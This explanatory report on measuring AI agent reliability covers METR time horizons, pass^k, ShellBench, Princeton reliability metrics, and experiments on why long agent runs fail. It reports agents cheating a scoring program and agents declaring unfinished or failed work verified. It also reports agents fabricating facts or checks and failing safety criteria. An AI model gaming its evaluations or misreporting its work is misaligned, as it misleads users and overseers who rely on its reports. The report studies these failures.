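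For someone who wanted the work done, the relevant figure is 11 hours, which counts cheating as failure. It is slightly below METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, a model released months earlier. It may understate what the model could do without cheating, since the model might have been able to complete some of those tasks honestly. Leaving out the runs in which it cheated would probably make the 71-hour estimate too high, because an agent is likely to cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest, and the remaining runs would be easier than average. The 270-hour figure is hard to defend as a measure of anything except the ability to get past the scoring program.

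### The update of November 2026

On 20 November METR published new evaluations with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) focuses on abilities that could speed up AI research.

The most quoted results reached the public through the press. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report by The Information, says that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that leading models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow tenfold each year, faster than the trend since 2019 but slower than METR's January estimate for the period since 2024.

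These figures are consistent with the earlier series. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February, and GPT-6 Astra came out about seven months later. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would have grown to about 45 hours by then, close to a 40-hour week. This agreement is weak evidence, however, because Opus 4.6's interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and applying the same growth to that interval gives a range of about 20 to 250 hours.

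Longer tasks let METR measure beyond the limit it reached in the spring, but they make it even harder to establish how long the tasks take people. Having four people attempt a 40-hour task would require up to 160 hours of skilled work and give METR only one data point. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the added tasks as "estimated" to take people far longer than the original set. If the estimates are off by a factor of two, a task listed at 40 hours could take 20 or 80.

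The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score and does not rely on how long tasks take humans. Nguyen and Fithian call it a major alternative to METR's approach, though its units are harder to interpret than hours of work. Naam reports a rule of thumb that a five-point rise on the index has corresponded to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's own version of the index to estimate that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

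Todd's estimate is also close to a working week, but it is an extrapolation rather than a separate measurement. It depends on a relationship observed on shorter tasks continuing to hold on longer ones, where METR's measurements were weakest.

### Work without a clean score

Even if METR had measured perfectly how long its tasks take people, it would still be unclear how closely those tasks resemble ordinary work. METR's original paper listed several systematic differences, which Witkin quotes. A program must be able to score every task, so there is less room for open-ended answers and value judgements. None of the tasks involves dealing with other agents. Few require the agent to conserve a limited resource, and very few carry heavy penalties for mistakes.

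The subscriptions task differs on nearly all of these points. Lee adds that in a real workplace, the goal may change during the work, and people may disagree afterward about whether the job was done well.

Witkin concludes that we can learn "almost nothing" from METR's benchmark about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers, and doubts that it measures anything of substance. The second claim is much harder to defend than the first. Nguyen and Fithian found that the time METR's tasks take humans is, overall, a good guide to how difficult they are for AI, despite the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. The chart therefore tracks some real improvement, at least on software tasks with clear instructions.

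METR accepts much of the criticism. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their performance fell substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. An agent with a horizon of a working week on METR's tasks could therefore have a horizon of a few minutes in one occupation and months in another. Naam uses companies' internal data, including OpenAI's estimates for its own research tasks, to argue that horizons for real research work are far shorter than METR's chart implies.

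In its November update, METR tried to test some of this missing judgement. According to Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers scored the designs. Much of METR's own work consists of choosing what to test and recognising whether a result would be meaningful. Press accounts differ on how well the models did. Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

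The models did worse than people at another task, scoring philosophical arguments. No program can check such a judgement, so verifiable rewards do little to train it. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is about to join UC Berkeley, told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. He welcomed the more creative evaluations but thought a fuller understanding would need much more work.

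Two tasks are a small sample for measuring judgement, and both come from the kind of work METR cares about most. The score for designing evaluations also depends on how demanding the researchers were. A model that never succeeds may be only somewhat worse than an experienced colleague if the researchers would turn down nine out of ten of that colleague's proposals. But if they would accept most of them, the model is missing something basic, even if it can finish long programming tasks.

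## Whether agents succeed every time

A time horizon is an average over many tasks and several runs of each, but someone who gives an agent a job gets one run of one task. An average can include both tasks that the agent always completes and tasks that it always fails, as it does for GPT-5 on METR's tasks. Running the same task repeatedly shows whether the agent completes it every time.

### Pass@k and pass^k

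Suppose an agent has a probability p of completing a particular task in one run, and every run starts afresh. Then for that task:

pass@1 = p,  pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,  pass^k = pᵏ

The value of p differs from task to task, so testers calculate each measure for each task and then average the results. Averaging p first would give the wrong answer. For example, if an agent always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the other half, its pass^3 is 50%, but cubing its average success rate would give 12.5%.

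Testers can't observe p directly, so they estimate it from a handful of runs. They estimate pass^k as the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. If four of five runs succeed, for example, four of the ten possible groups of three contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 40%.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) credits pass^k to τ-bench ("tau-bench"), a test of customer-service agents that Shunyu Yao and colleagues released in 2024. The agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a written policy, and changes bookings or issues refunds. A program then compares the company's database with the state it should be in. Consistency matters a great deal in this kind of work because if an agent grants a refund in three runs out of five and refuses it in the other two, the company is treating identical customers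 differently.

Pass@k suits jobs like the poem, where the user can discard bad attempts without harm. Pass@1 is the relevant figure for someone who delegates the subscriptions task once, but if they schedule it every month, pass^k matters too. An agent that gets the task right 90% of the time has only a 28% chance of completing all twelve runs in a year without a mistake. Pass^k also matters to anyone who tries an agent once, likes the result and starts relying on it, because a single trial is informative only if the agent behaves consistently.

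### A hundred everyday tasks

In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) tested agents on requests like those people send to personal assistants. They started with more than 10 million real requests from users who had agreed to share them, grouped similar ones, and had a model write a scenario for each of 233 groups. Developers turned scenarios like these into 100 tasks. Each task comes with an invented workspace of e-mails, calendars, receipts and saved web pages, typically 188 files. Some files are out of date, and some workspaces contain phishing e-mails. Two people checked each workspace, and two senior reviewers had to accept the finished task.

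The researchers ran 12 models in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, three times each, except for one model that they left out of one harness. There were 53,100 runs in total. The median run took 1.3 minutes in the fastest harness and 2.9 minutes in the slowest, so the results concern short jobs.

Ninety of the tasks each have a list of yes-or-no criteria. The lists contain 721 criteria in total, and slightly more than half concern safety. A run passes only if it meets every criterion for its task. Programs score the other ten tasks.

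One task asks the agent to choose a restaurant for four people with different diets and to name the files that settled the budget and the timing. Of 531 attempts, 522 chose the right restaurant, but only 152 passed. In 331 attempts, the agent's only fault was not naming all the required files, and these attempts got the same score as one that recommended a closed restaurant. Most diners would be happy with any of the 522 answers, but for an expense claim, a missing source could make the answer useless. When Koc and colleagues dropped the criteria about naming sources and avoiding outdated information, GPT-6 Astra's pass rate rose from 62.5% to 74.7%, and that of GPT-6 Luna, the weakest model, from 18.8% to 38.4%.

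These are the original results for nine of the models, averaged over harnesses and levels of effort:

| Model | Passed in one run | Passed in all three runs | Runs that failed a safety criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | 9.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% | 12.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 45.8% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 44.8% | 20.6% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 47.4% | 26.0% | 14.4% |
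| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% | 16.2% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 35.4% | 19.4% | 14.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1% | 7.5% | 24.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 8.5% | 20.6% |

The choice of harness made little difference on average. Average scores by harness ranged from 42.9% to 45.2%, and the choice of model accounted for 95.7% of the variation in scores. Among the five strongest models, the model's share fell to 65.6% and the harness's share rose to 16.5%. As in the earlier harness studies, these shares depend on how different the chosen models are.

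GPT-6.1 Sol, which was also one of the models under test, judged whether each criterion was met. To check its accuracy, human annotators graded 290 individual decisions without seeing the judge's verdicts. They reached a usable verdict on 278, and the judge agreed with 89.9% of these. The annotators confirmed 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails. A typical task has seven or eight criteria, and one wrong verdict can change the result, so the judge may well be less accurate on whole tasks, which nobody checked by hand, than on single criteria.

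The 62.5% also doesn't estimate how often an agent gets everyday requests right. The researchers selected the tasks partly through an automated review of difficulty and fairness, and a set with more easy tasks would have produced higher scores. The researchers also ran the models in other harnesses. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* points out that they did not test Muse, Dots or Claude Duet as customers use them.

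### GPT-6 Astra over three runs

GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of single runs. It passed at least one run in three on 75.1% of tasks and all three on 48.8%. If every run had an independent 62.5% chance of success, these figures would be

pass@3 = 1 − 0.375³ = 95%,  pass^3 = 0.625³ = 24%

Astra therefore had far fewer tasks that it sometimes completed than independence predicts. The three published rates are enough to work out the full distribution:

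| Successes in three runs | Independent runs at 62.5% | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 24.4% | 48.8% |
| Two | 43.9% | 14.8% |
| One | 26.4% | 11.5% |
| None | 5.3% | 24.9% |

Failures clustered on particular tasks. Astra got the same result every time on about three-quarters of the tasks and varying results on the rest. The overall score doesn't show this variation. For the configurations tested, the average score typically changed by only about two percentage points between attempts, because about as many tasks went from success to failure as from failure to success.

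The distribution also shows that a trial run is quite informative about the next run. Astra had an 86% chance of succeeding again on the same task after a success, but only a 23% chance after a failure, so trying again after a failure usually doesn't help. A second attempt could go worse in practice than in the test, because the researchers gave every run a fresh workspace, while a real user's second attempt starts with whatever the first one left behind.

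Systematic habits explain some of the clustering. In eight of nine attempts at the restaurant task in the Codex harness, GPT-6.1 Sol met every requirement except naming its sources. In OpenClaw, this happened in one of nine attempts. A model with such a habit will keep making the same omission, however often the user runs it. For the same reason, comparing answers from three copies of an agent gives less protection than it would if their errors were independent. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together.

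Some of the variation comes from the grading, however. When Koc and colleagues had the judge grade the same 40 submissions repeatedly, six received at least one pass and one fail. Astra may therefore be somewhat more consistent than its 48.8% suggests.

### Correct work that fails on safety

Across all the runs, 15.7% failed at least one safety criterion. Many of these also got the task wrong, but 2,589 met every correctness criterion, about one in ten of all the runs that did so. One task, for example, requires the agent to use a private calendar entry to choose a clinic appointment without revealing the entry in its reply.

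Some of the most alarming failure rates partly measure whether an answer is complete. In one task, 79.5% of attempts failed a criterion that required the agent to make sure someone would collect a child from school. An answer that doesn't mention the school run fails, even if the agent did nothing to disrupt the arrangement. A user might still miss the pickup because of this omission, but it differs from doing something forbidden. Agents can also fail six of the ten safety criteria they failed most often, in the part of the test set aside for public release, by leaving something out.

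More seriously, 40.3% of attempts at a task about freight bills recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment, which would lose money for a business that followed the advice.

The human annotators agreed with 81 of the judge's 84 passes on safety, but with only 10 of its 17 fails. If the judge was similarly harsh elsewhere, the true rate of safety failures would be lower than 15.7%, though 17 fails are too few to calculate a precise correction. Koc and colleagues did not grade how serious each failure was.

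### The Princeton measures

Rabanser and colleagues, a group at Princeton University, borrowed their approach from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers assess more than a system's average performance. They divide reliability into four parts:

- **Consistency**: the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task.
- **Robustness**: it still works when tools fail, data formats change or the user words the request differently.
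- **Predictability**: its stated confidence shows when it is likely to be wrong.
- **Safety**: it rarely breaks rules, and the harm is limited when it does.

They measure these with twelve metrics, each of which runs from 0 to 1. For *outcome consistency*, they run each of T tasks several times and find the share of successes p̂ₜ for each task. The score is

C = (1/T) ∑ₜ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

A task that the agent always completes or always fails contributes 1. A task with three successes in five runs contributes (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04.

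*Prompt robustness* compares accuracy on reworded requests with accuracy on the originals:

R = min(accuracy on reworded requests / accuracy on original requests, 1)

If an agent handles 80% of requests as originally worded and 68% when they are reworded, it scores 0.85. The researchers give the example of a user who writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

For predictability, they ask the agent after each task how confident it is that it succeeded. They then compare this confidence c, between 0 and 1, with the outcome y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

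P = 1 − (1/T) ∑ᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Suppose two agents each succeed 70% of the time. One always reports 70% confidence and scores 0.79. Its confidence is accurate on average but doesn't help a user decide which results to check. The other reports 95% when it has succeeded and 30% when it has failed, and it scores 0.97. A user could accept the second agent's confident results and check only the rest.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026 on 165 general research questions from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The original τ-bench set had 50 airline tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them. Each agent did every task five times and then again under altered conditions, such as simulated tool failures and requests reworded with typos and abbreviations.

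Their main finding is that reliability rose much less than accuracy over those two years. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Agents often failed to repeat their successes. They coped well with failing tools but not always with reworded requests, which surprised the researchers. Models became better at estimating their average success rate, but on GAIA they did not become better at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the most recent models were worse at it.

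Part of the gap between reliability and accuracy may come from how the overall score is calculated. It is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and consistency has three parts. One of these is outcome consistency, or whether an agent repeatedly gets the same result, so it counts for only a ninth of the total. Another ninth depends on whether the agent takes similar steps each time, which a user who only wants the subscriptions cancelled may not care about. Two of the three robustness measures were already close to their maximum for most models, so they had little room to improve.

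Outcome consistency can fall even as an agent gets better. An agent that always completes half of its tasks and never completes the rest has a perfect consistency of 1. Suppose an improved version always completes 70% of the tasks and completes each of the others three times in five. Its pass@1 rises from 50% to 88% and its pass^5 from 50% to 72%, but its consistency drops to 0.71. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task. A simpler explanation for some of this could be that small models fail the same hard tasks every time.

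The top models on ShellBench are newer than any in the study, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the ShellBench results offer a rough check on whether the finding holds for newer models. Applying the formula for outcome consistency to the published rates gives a score of 0.77 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.71 for the average combination of model and harness. Astra's pass@1 was 18 percentage points above the average, so consistency again differs much less than accuracy. But its pass^3 was 21 points above the average (48.8% against 28.2%). Whether reliability lags behind accuracy therefore depends on the measure, and pass^3 is the more relevant one for people who need a job done correctly every time.

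The finding also depends on the kind of work. Princeton University's *Key Findings*, a summary on the group's public dashboard, warns that the same agent can be reliable on customer-service tasks and unreliable on open-ended ones, or the reverse. It argues that the required level of reliability should depend on whether a person reviews the output. A programmer who reads every suggestion can tolerate an assistant that is wrong one time in ten. The same error rate may be unacceptable in unattended work if nobody can tell in advance which results will be wrong.

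### Simple questions and their variants

A model that can solve research-level mathematics may still get a trivial question wrong, or answer it correctly and then miss a slightly altered version. In November 2026 Google released Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark of 544 elementary questions, some with images, that cover 20 basic abilities. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* explains that the benchmark aims to test whether models can solve such questions, and slight variations of them, every time.

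These are chatbot questions that require no actions, but an agent working from screenshots has to do something similar at almost every step, such as finding the grey button under the second heading. As calculated earlier, a 1% error rate on such steps would ruin most 100-step runs if the agent never caught its mistakes.

Google reports that leading models made significant progress on the benchmark over the preceding six months, which suggests that reliability on simple things is still improving. However, future scores may be hard to compare with current ones because Google is trying to keep the questions up to date. It is running a competition until 15 December for everyday questions that models still get wrong. If these additions make the benchmark harder, scores could fall even though the models have not become worse.

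### Does reliability follow from accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent with perfect accuracy would also be perfectly consistent, since it would succeed every time. The same constraint applies, less tightly, to agents that are nearly perfect. If the runs of each task are independent of one another, pass^3 is lowest when all tasks are equally difficult for the agent and highest when the agent either always or never completes each task:

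| pass@1 | Lowest possible pass^3 | Highest possible pass^3 |
|---|---|---|
| 62.5% | 24% | 62.5% |
| 90% | 73% | 90% |
| 99% | 97% | 99% |

Two agents with the same accuracy can differ by 38 percentage points in how often they succeed three times in a row if that accuracy is 62.5%, but by only two points if it is 99%. A developer who wants agents to repeat their successes could therefore reasonably focus on accuracy and expect consistency to follow.

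ShellBench gives this view some support. The four most accurate models rank in the same order on pass^3 as on pass@1. Of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs, 78% were on tasks that it completed all three times. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was about a third as accurate, the figure was 36%.

Rabanser and colleagues reply that agents are far from perfect on realistic work, and will probably stay that way because researchers keep designing harder tests. Users also give better agents harder jobs. When accuracy is well below 100%, agents with similar accuracy can differ a lot in consistency. In OpenClaw, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 49.3% of single runs and Muse Wonder Full passed 48.7%, but Claude passed all three runs on 32.3% of tasks and Muse on 24.3%. In Codex, Muse passed almost the same share of single runs, 49.4%, but passed all three on 31.3% of tasks. These are some of the largest gaps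 among 59 combinations, so chance probably accounts for part of them.

Pan and colleagues, who come from reliability engineering, object to inferring reliability from accuracy at all. In their field, anyone who claims that a system is reliable has to define failure, specify the conditions of use and provide evidence gathered under those conditions. A benchmark score is evidence only for the benchmark's conditions, and it may no longer apply once someone changes the model, a tool or the instructions. If an agent notices that it lacks necessary information and asks a person, they would also count that as reliable behaviour, but a benchmark that scores only finished work would count the run as a failure.

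Safety has the strongest case for being treated as a property separate from accuracy. Gemini 4 Carbon passed far more ShellBench runs than Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it also failed safety criteria more often. Some of Gemini's safety failures were runs that produced no files, which automatically failed every criterion. But among runs that met every correctness criterion, Gemini failed on safety 13.8% of the time and Kimi 6.8%. Accuracy limits how often an agent can fail, but not how much damage a single failure can do. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of two file-management agents that each complete 80% of their tasks. One occasionally puts a file in the wrong folder, and the other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive.

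## Experiments on why long runs go wrong

Repeating a task shows how often an agent fails, but to find out why, researchers have to change one condition at a time. They have mostly done this with artificial tasks and open models, so the strongest current agents may not share every weakness these experiments reveal.

### Errors that lead to more errors

The simplest formula for compounding errors assumes that the chance of a mistake is the same at every step. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one of the words, looked up its number and added that number to a running total.

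The researchers tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them reason before answering. All but the two smallest did the first step almost perfectly. Yet even the best, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. The models also made more mistakes per turn as the run went on.

Two likely causes were the growing length of the conversation, which might confuse the model, and the mistakes in it, which the model might be reacting to. To separate them, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with their own and varied how many were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose, even though the history was the same length, so length was not the only cause.

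Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. A model trained to predict text may continue a list full of mistakes with another mistake, because that is the most likely continuation. Larger models did better on long runs. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which have hundreds of billions of parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy also fell as the researchers added errors to it.

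The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right instead of continuing the text. They also suggest that the models may have approached each turn afresh because they no longer had access to their reasoning from earlier turns. The leading agents of 2026 also reason before they act, so this narrow form of self-conditioning may no longer affect them much. However, the experiment covered only one family of reasoning models, from 2025.

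The researchers also looked for the effect in records of agents failing more realistic tests. They judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA's research questions, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on simulated household tasks. These figures include cases where an agent misjudged its progress because of something it had written earlier, and the researchers admit that such judgements are subjective. Even an agent that reasons carefully could make this mistake, because its reasoning may start from the same wrong belief.

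Two attempted remedies had mixed results. Asking the models to recheck the total at every turn helped Gemma at first, but the extra text filled its context window sooner and its accuracy then collapsed. Deleting all but the most recent turns worked much better, because this task requires only the last total and the next word. An agent that is cancelling subscriptions could not safely delete its early turns, because it still needs the user's first instruction at step 100.

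### Losing the place in a long list

Much office work means repeating a simple task many times, such as checking every line of a bank statement. In *Staying on Task*, Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg (2026) asked models to transform every record in a long list and write out the full result. The tasks included working out sums, sorting codes, looking up words and rearranging tables. They varied the length of the list, the difficulty of each record and the format separately. Seven open models each processed 1,440 documents.

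The best of the seven models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, got 91% of records right when the input and output together came to about 4,000 tokens, but only 55% at 128,000 tokens. Falcon-H1 dropped from 72% to 4%, and the average across all seven fell by 63%. The decline also depended on the operation. At the longest length, DeepSeek got 96% of the sums right but only 26% of the table entries.

Even these percentages may overstate how well the models do on work in which every line has to be correct. At 128,000 tokens, DeepSeek completed 41 of 240 documents without an error, and four of the seven models produced no error-free documents. Anyone using a document with errors would first have to find the bad lines.

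Numbering the records greatly improved accuracy because the model could use the numbers to keep its place. At the longest length, removing the numbers reduced accuracy by 16% for sums, 64% for sorting and 66% for looking up words. This did more harm than shuffling the numbered records, even though shuffling also forced the model to put them back in order.

The scoring accounts for some of this. Without numbers, the scoring program matched each answer to a record by its position, so one skipped line could cause every later answer to be marked wrong. That penalty is fair if the answers go into the next column of a ledger, but too harsh if the user only wants a set of sorted lists. However, the models did lose track of which record they were on. They were often still following the instruction to sort, producing a correctly sorted list whose codes didn't match those in the record.

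Willette and colleagues turned reasoning off and gave the models no tools. An agent with tools could write a short program to sort a thousand lists, and the program would not lose its place. A program helps less when each record needs a judgement, such as whether a payment is for a subscription. The results also don't show how the leading closed models would do, because the researchers left them out after trial runs in which they often declined the task, stopped early or asked for clarification. The researchers recommend numbering the records and working in small batches, which takes little effort with any model.

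### Longer tasks, collapses and memory

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks, sorted by how long a person would need to do them. Each model attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, giving 23,392 completed runs. In the simpler harness, the average success rate was 76% on tasks of up to 5 minutes, 60% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, 51% on tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours, and 52% on longer tasks.

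The decline varied greatly by type of work. These are average scores with partial credit, where 1 means that the agent completed every part of the task:

| Type of work | Up to 5 minutes | 5 to 30 minutes | 30 minutes to 2 hours | Over 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

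One reason is that the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how much an agent has to do. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a programming task of the same length needs 15 to 25. The study also used different tasks at each length, so the longer ones may have been harder for other reasons.

A model's results on short tasks did not always predict its results on long ones. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B both succeeded on about 75% of the shortest tasks, but on the longest, Llama succeeded on 55% and Qwen on 34%. GLM-4.5 Air ranked first on the shortest tasks and fourth on the longest.

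Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than a constant error rate would predict. They compare two models' results with the compounding formula's predictions, and for Qwen3 30B they treat tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours as four times as long as the shortest ones. In the same calculation for all ten models, eight did better on those tasks than the formula predicts, and GLM-4.5 Air fell short by only two percentage points. The study shows that agents do worse on longer tasks, but it is weak evidence that errors accelerate.

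The researchers also tried to detect *meltdowns*, in which an agent stops making coherent progress. Their program measures the entropy, or variety, of the last five tool calls and flags a run when it rises above 1.711 bits. It flagged 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs on the longest tasks and 13% of MiniMax M2.5's, but almost none of the weaker models' runs. Khanal and colleagues suggest that strong models melt down more because they try more ambitious strategies.

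A simpler explanation may be that the measure mostly detects varied work, which would also explain why the most successful models had the highest rates. The entropy of five tool calls exceeds 1.711 bits only if they include at least four different tools. The program could therefore flag an agent that searches the web, opens a page, writes a file and runs a command, even though those steps may be sensible. It misses an agent that repeats the same failed search, because the entropy of those calls is zero.

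*Vending-Bench*, from February 2025, gives clearer examples of runs that collapsed. An agent manages a simulated vending business. Each decision is simple, but a run can exceed 20 million tokens. The hard part is maintaining what Chen and colleagues call *coherence*, which means continuing to act on one goal and one plan. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that every model in the first tests had runs that went off course. The agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in loops. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the results do not show how often current agents collapse in this way.

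In their second harness, Khanal and colleagues gave each model a notepad to counter forgetting and showed it its notes again at every step. On tasks of more than half an hour, none of the ten models did better with the notepad. Kimi K2.5's average score fell from 0.85 to 0.71 and Mistral Small 3.2's from 0.71 to 0.58, while six models' scores changed by 0.03 or less.

The notepad had little chance to help in this experiment because the model could already see the history of the run, and the notes mostly repeated it. Writing them also used up steps and tokens, which the researchers limited to 70 steps and 120,000 input tokens per run. The result is a good reason not to add notes to runs that fit in the context window, but it is weak evidence about longer runs, where the notes may be the only record of what the agent did earlier.

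The study recommends splitting long tasks into short ones, and estimates that this could raise DeepSeek V3's success rate from 80% on the longest tasks to the 93% it achieved on the shortest. But the agent has to complete every part, so if a task has four parts and each succeeds 93% of the time, the whole task succeeds only about 75% of the time, which is worse than the 80% without splitting. Splitting helps if a person or a program checks each part and has the agent redo the bad ones before it continues.

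### Early mistakes and unused evidence

Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs from two public collections to find out where errors begin. Most of the runs came from teams of agents that answered research questions. A separate instance of Claude read each run in full and recorded the earliest mistake that led to the failure and what happened afterwards.

That mistake typically came 18% of the way through the run, but the failure became visible much later. In 42% of the runs, the agent had enough information but made a wrong decision. In 26%, it made something up, such as a fact or the result of a check it had never performed. In another 11%, it misread or dropped a result.

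For 88 of the runs, human annotators had already marked the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. Claude chose the same step in 40 runs, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. When Claude chose an earlier step, it was usually because the plan or the list of known facts already contained the wrong assumption, but the agent did not act on it until the step the humans had marked.

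An example from another collection shows how an early mistake can use up a whole run. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code, then download the code and start a server. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking for Turner in the company chat. It then sent the question to a different colleague and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

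Wang and colleagues also cite *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), in which Wilson Lee proposes that departing from a "canonical path" causes agents to fail on long tasks. The 95 runs are consistent with this but cannot establish it, because an especially hard task might cause both an early mistake and a later failure that would have happened without the mistake. A better test would be to correct the early mistake, rerun the agent from that point and see how often it succeeds.

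In 68 of the 95 runs, the agents had evidence of the mistake before the run failed. They acted on it in only seven of those runs. In 41 runs, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and continued anyway. One agent, whose job was to check the distances to some gyms, noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Even when an agent noticed that it was in a loop and made a new plan, it usually kept the belief that had caused the loop.

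According to these numbers, a checker would often have had evidence to find in the failed runs. They don't measure how often agents ignore evidence in general, because the researchers studied only runs that failed. When an agent notices and repairs a mistake, the run is more likely to succeed and therefore to be missing from the sample.

Claude also judged which safeguards could have detected each mistake and done something about it:

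| Safeguard | Share of the 95 runs |
|---|---|
| A separate judge that reads the evidence | 74% |
| A fixed statement of the task and its limits | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the actual files or websites | 43% |
| A rule that stops a run when it stalls | 40% |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |

Returning the agent to its state just before the mistake would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agent would probably have repeated the mistake. All of these are Claude's opinions about what would have worked. Wang and colleagues had no human annotations to check them against, and nobody reran the tasks with the safeguards in place.

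### Reporting unfinished work as done

Chen and colleagues list declaring a half-finished job done as a typical failure on long tasks. Kimi K3, for example, wrote in its final reports that it had verified every requirement of tasks it had failed. In the trajectory study, 44 of the 95 failed runs included a check that wrongly approved something. Some agents also gave a tool a placeholder, such as "path to local copy", instead of a real file location, and carried on when the tool reported success.

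Sometimes the false report came from the harness rather than a model. In 26 of 58 runs of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent coordinates several others, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the coordinator and ended the run. In 25 of these runs, the harness then printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced. Human annotators had blamed 21 of those 25 failures on agents other than the coordinator. Wang and colleagues found these cases with a text search, so this result does not depend on Claude's judgement.

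Agents also hand in unfinished work when they know what is missing. For *AgentRewind* (2026), Zhuang, Chen and colleagues built 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden list of requirements. Each time the agent submits its work, a program identifies the first unmet requirement, and the agent can try again. A run fails after five submissions in a row that miss the same requirement.

GPT-5.4 failed on 38% of the tasks, Qwen3.7-Max on 27% and Kimi K2.5 on 72%. In those runs, the agent kept submitting work with the same defect after being told about it. An agent may submit something only to get more feedback, so this isn't quite the same as a false report. But a user who received the first submission and didn't have the program's list of requirements could easily mistake it for finished work.

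The cause of agents' false reports is less clear than the cause of models repeating their own errors. None of these studies changed one condition to see whether false reports became less common. Training on weak tests could be partly responsible. An agent may also mistakenly conclude that the work is complete after a faulty check, as Kimi K3 may have done in the game console task.

### Going back and trying again

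AgentRewind, a harness built by Zhuang and colleagues, lets an agent abandon a failed approach. The harness saves the agent's context and files each time the model makes a decision. When the agent concludes that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier point and writes a note about what it has learned. The harness restores the context and files from that point, adds the note, and lets the agent continue.

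The researchers compared AgentRewind with three alternatives, using GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. In the alternatives, the agent carried on from where it was, started again from the beginning with notes from earlier attempts, or carried on while a second model blocked unsafe actions. AgentRewind had the highest success rate with both models. Agents that simply carried on stopped improving earliest. Adding the second model to block unsafe actions made GPT-5.4 markedly worse and made little difference to GPT-5.4 mini.

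This seems to conflict with the finding that going back would have been enough in only 35 of 95 failed runs. The note probably explains much of the difference. An agent that goes back without one doesn't know that its first approach failed, so it is likely to make the same choice again. The agents in this test also had a program that reported what was wrong. An agent working on the subscriptions task would rarely have such reliable feedback.

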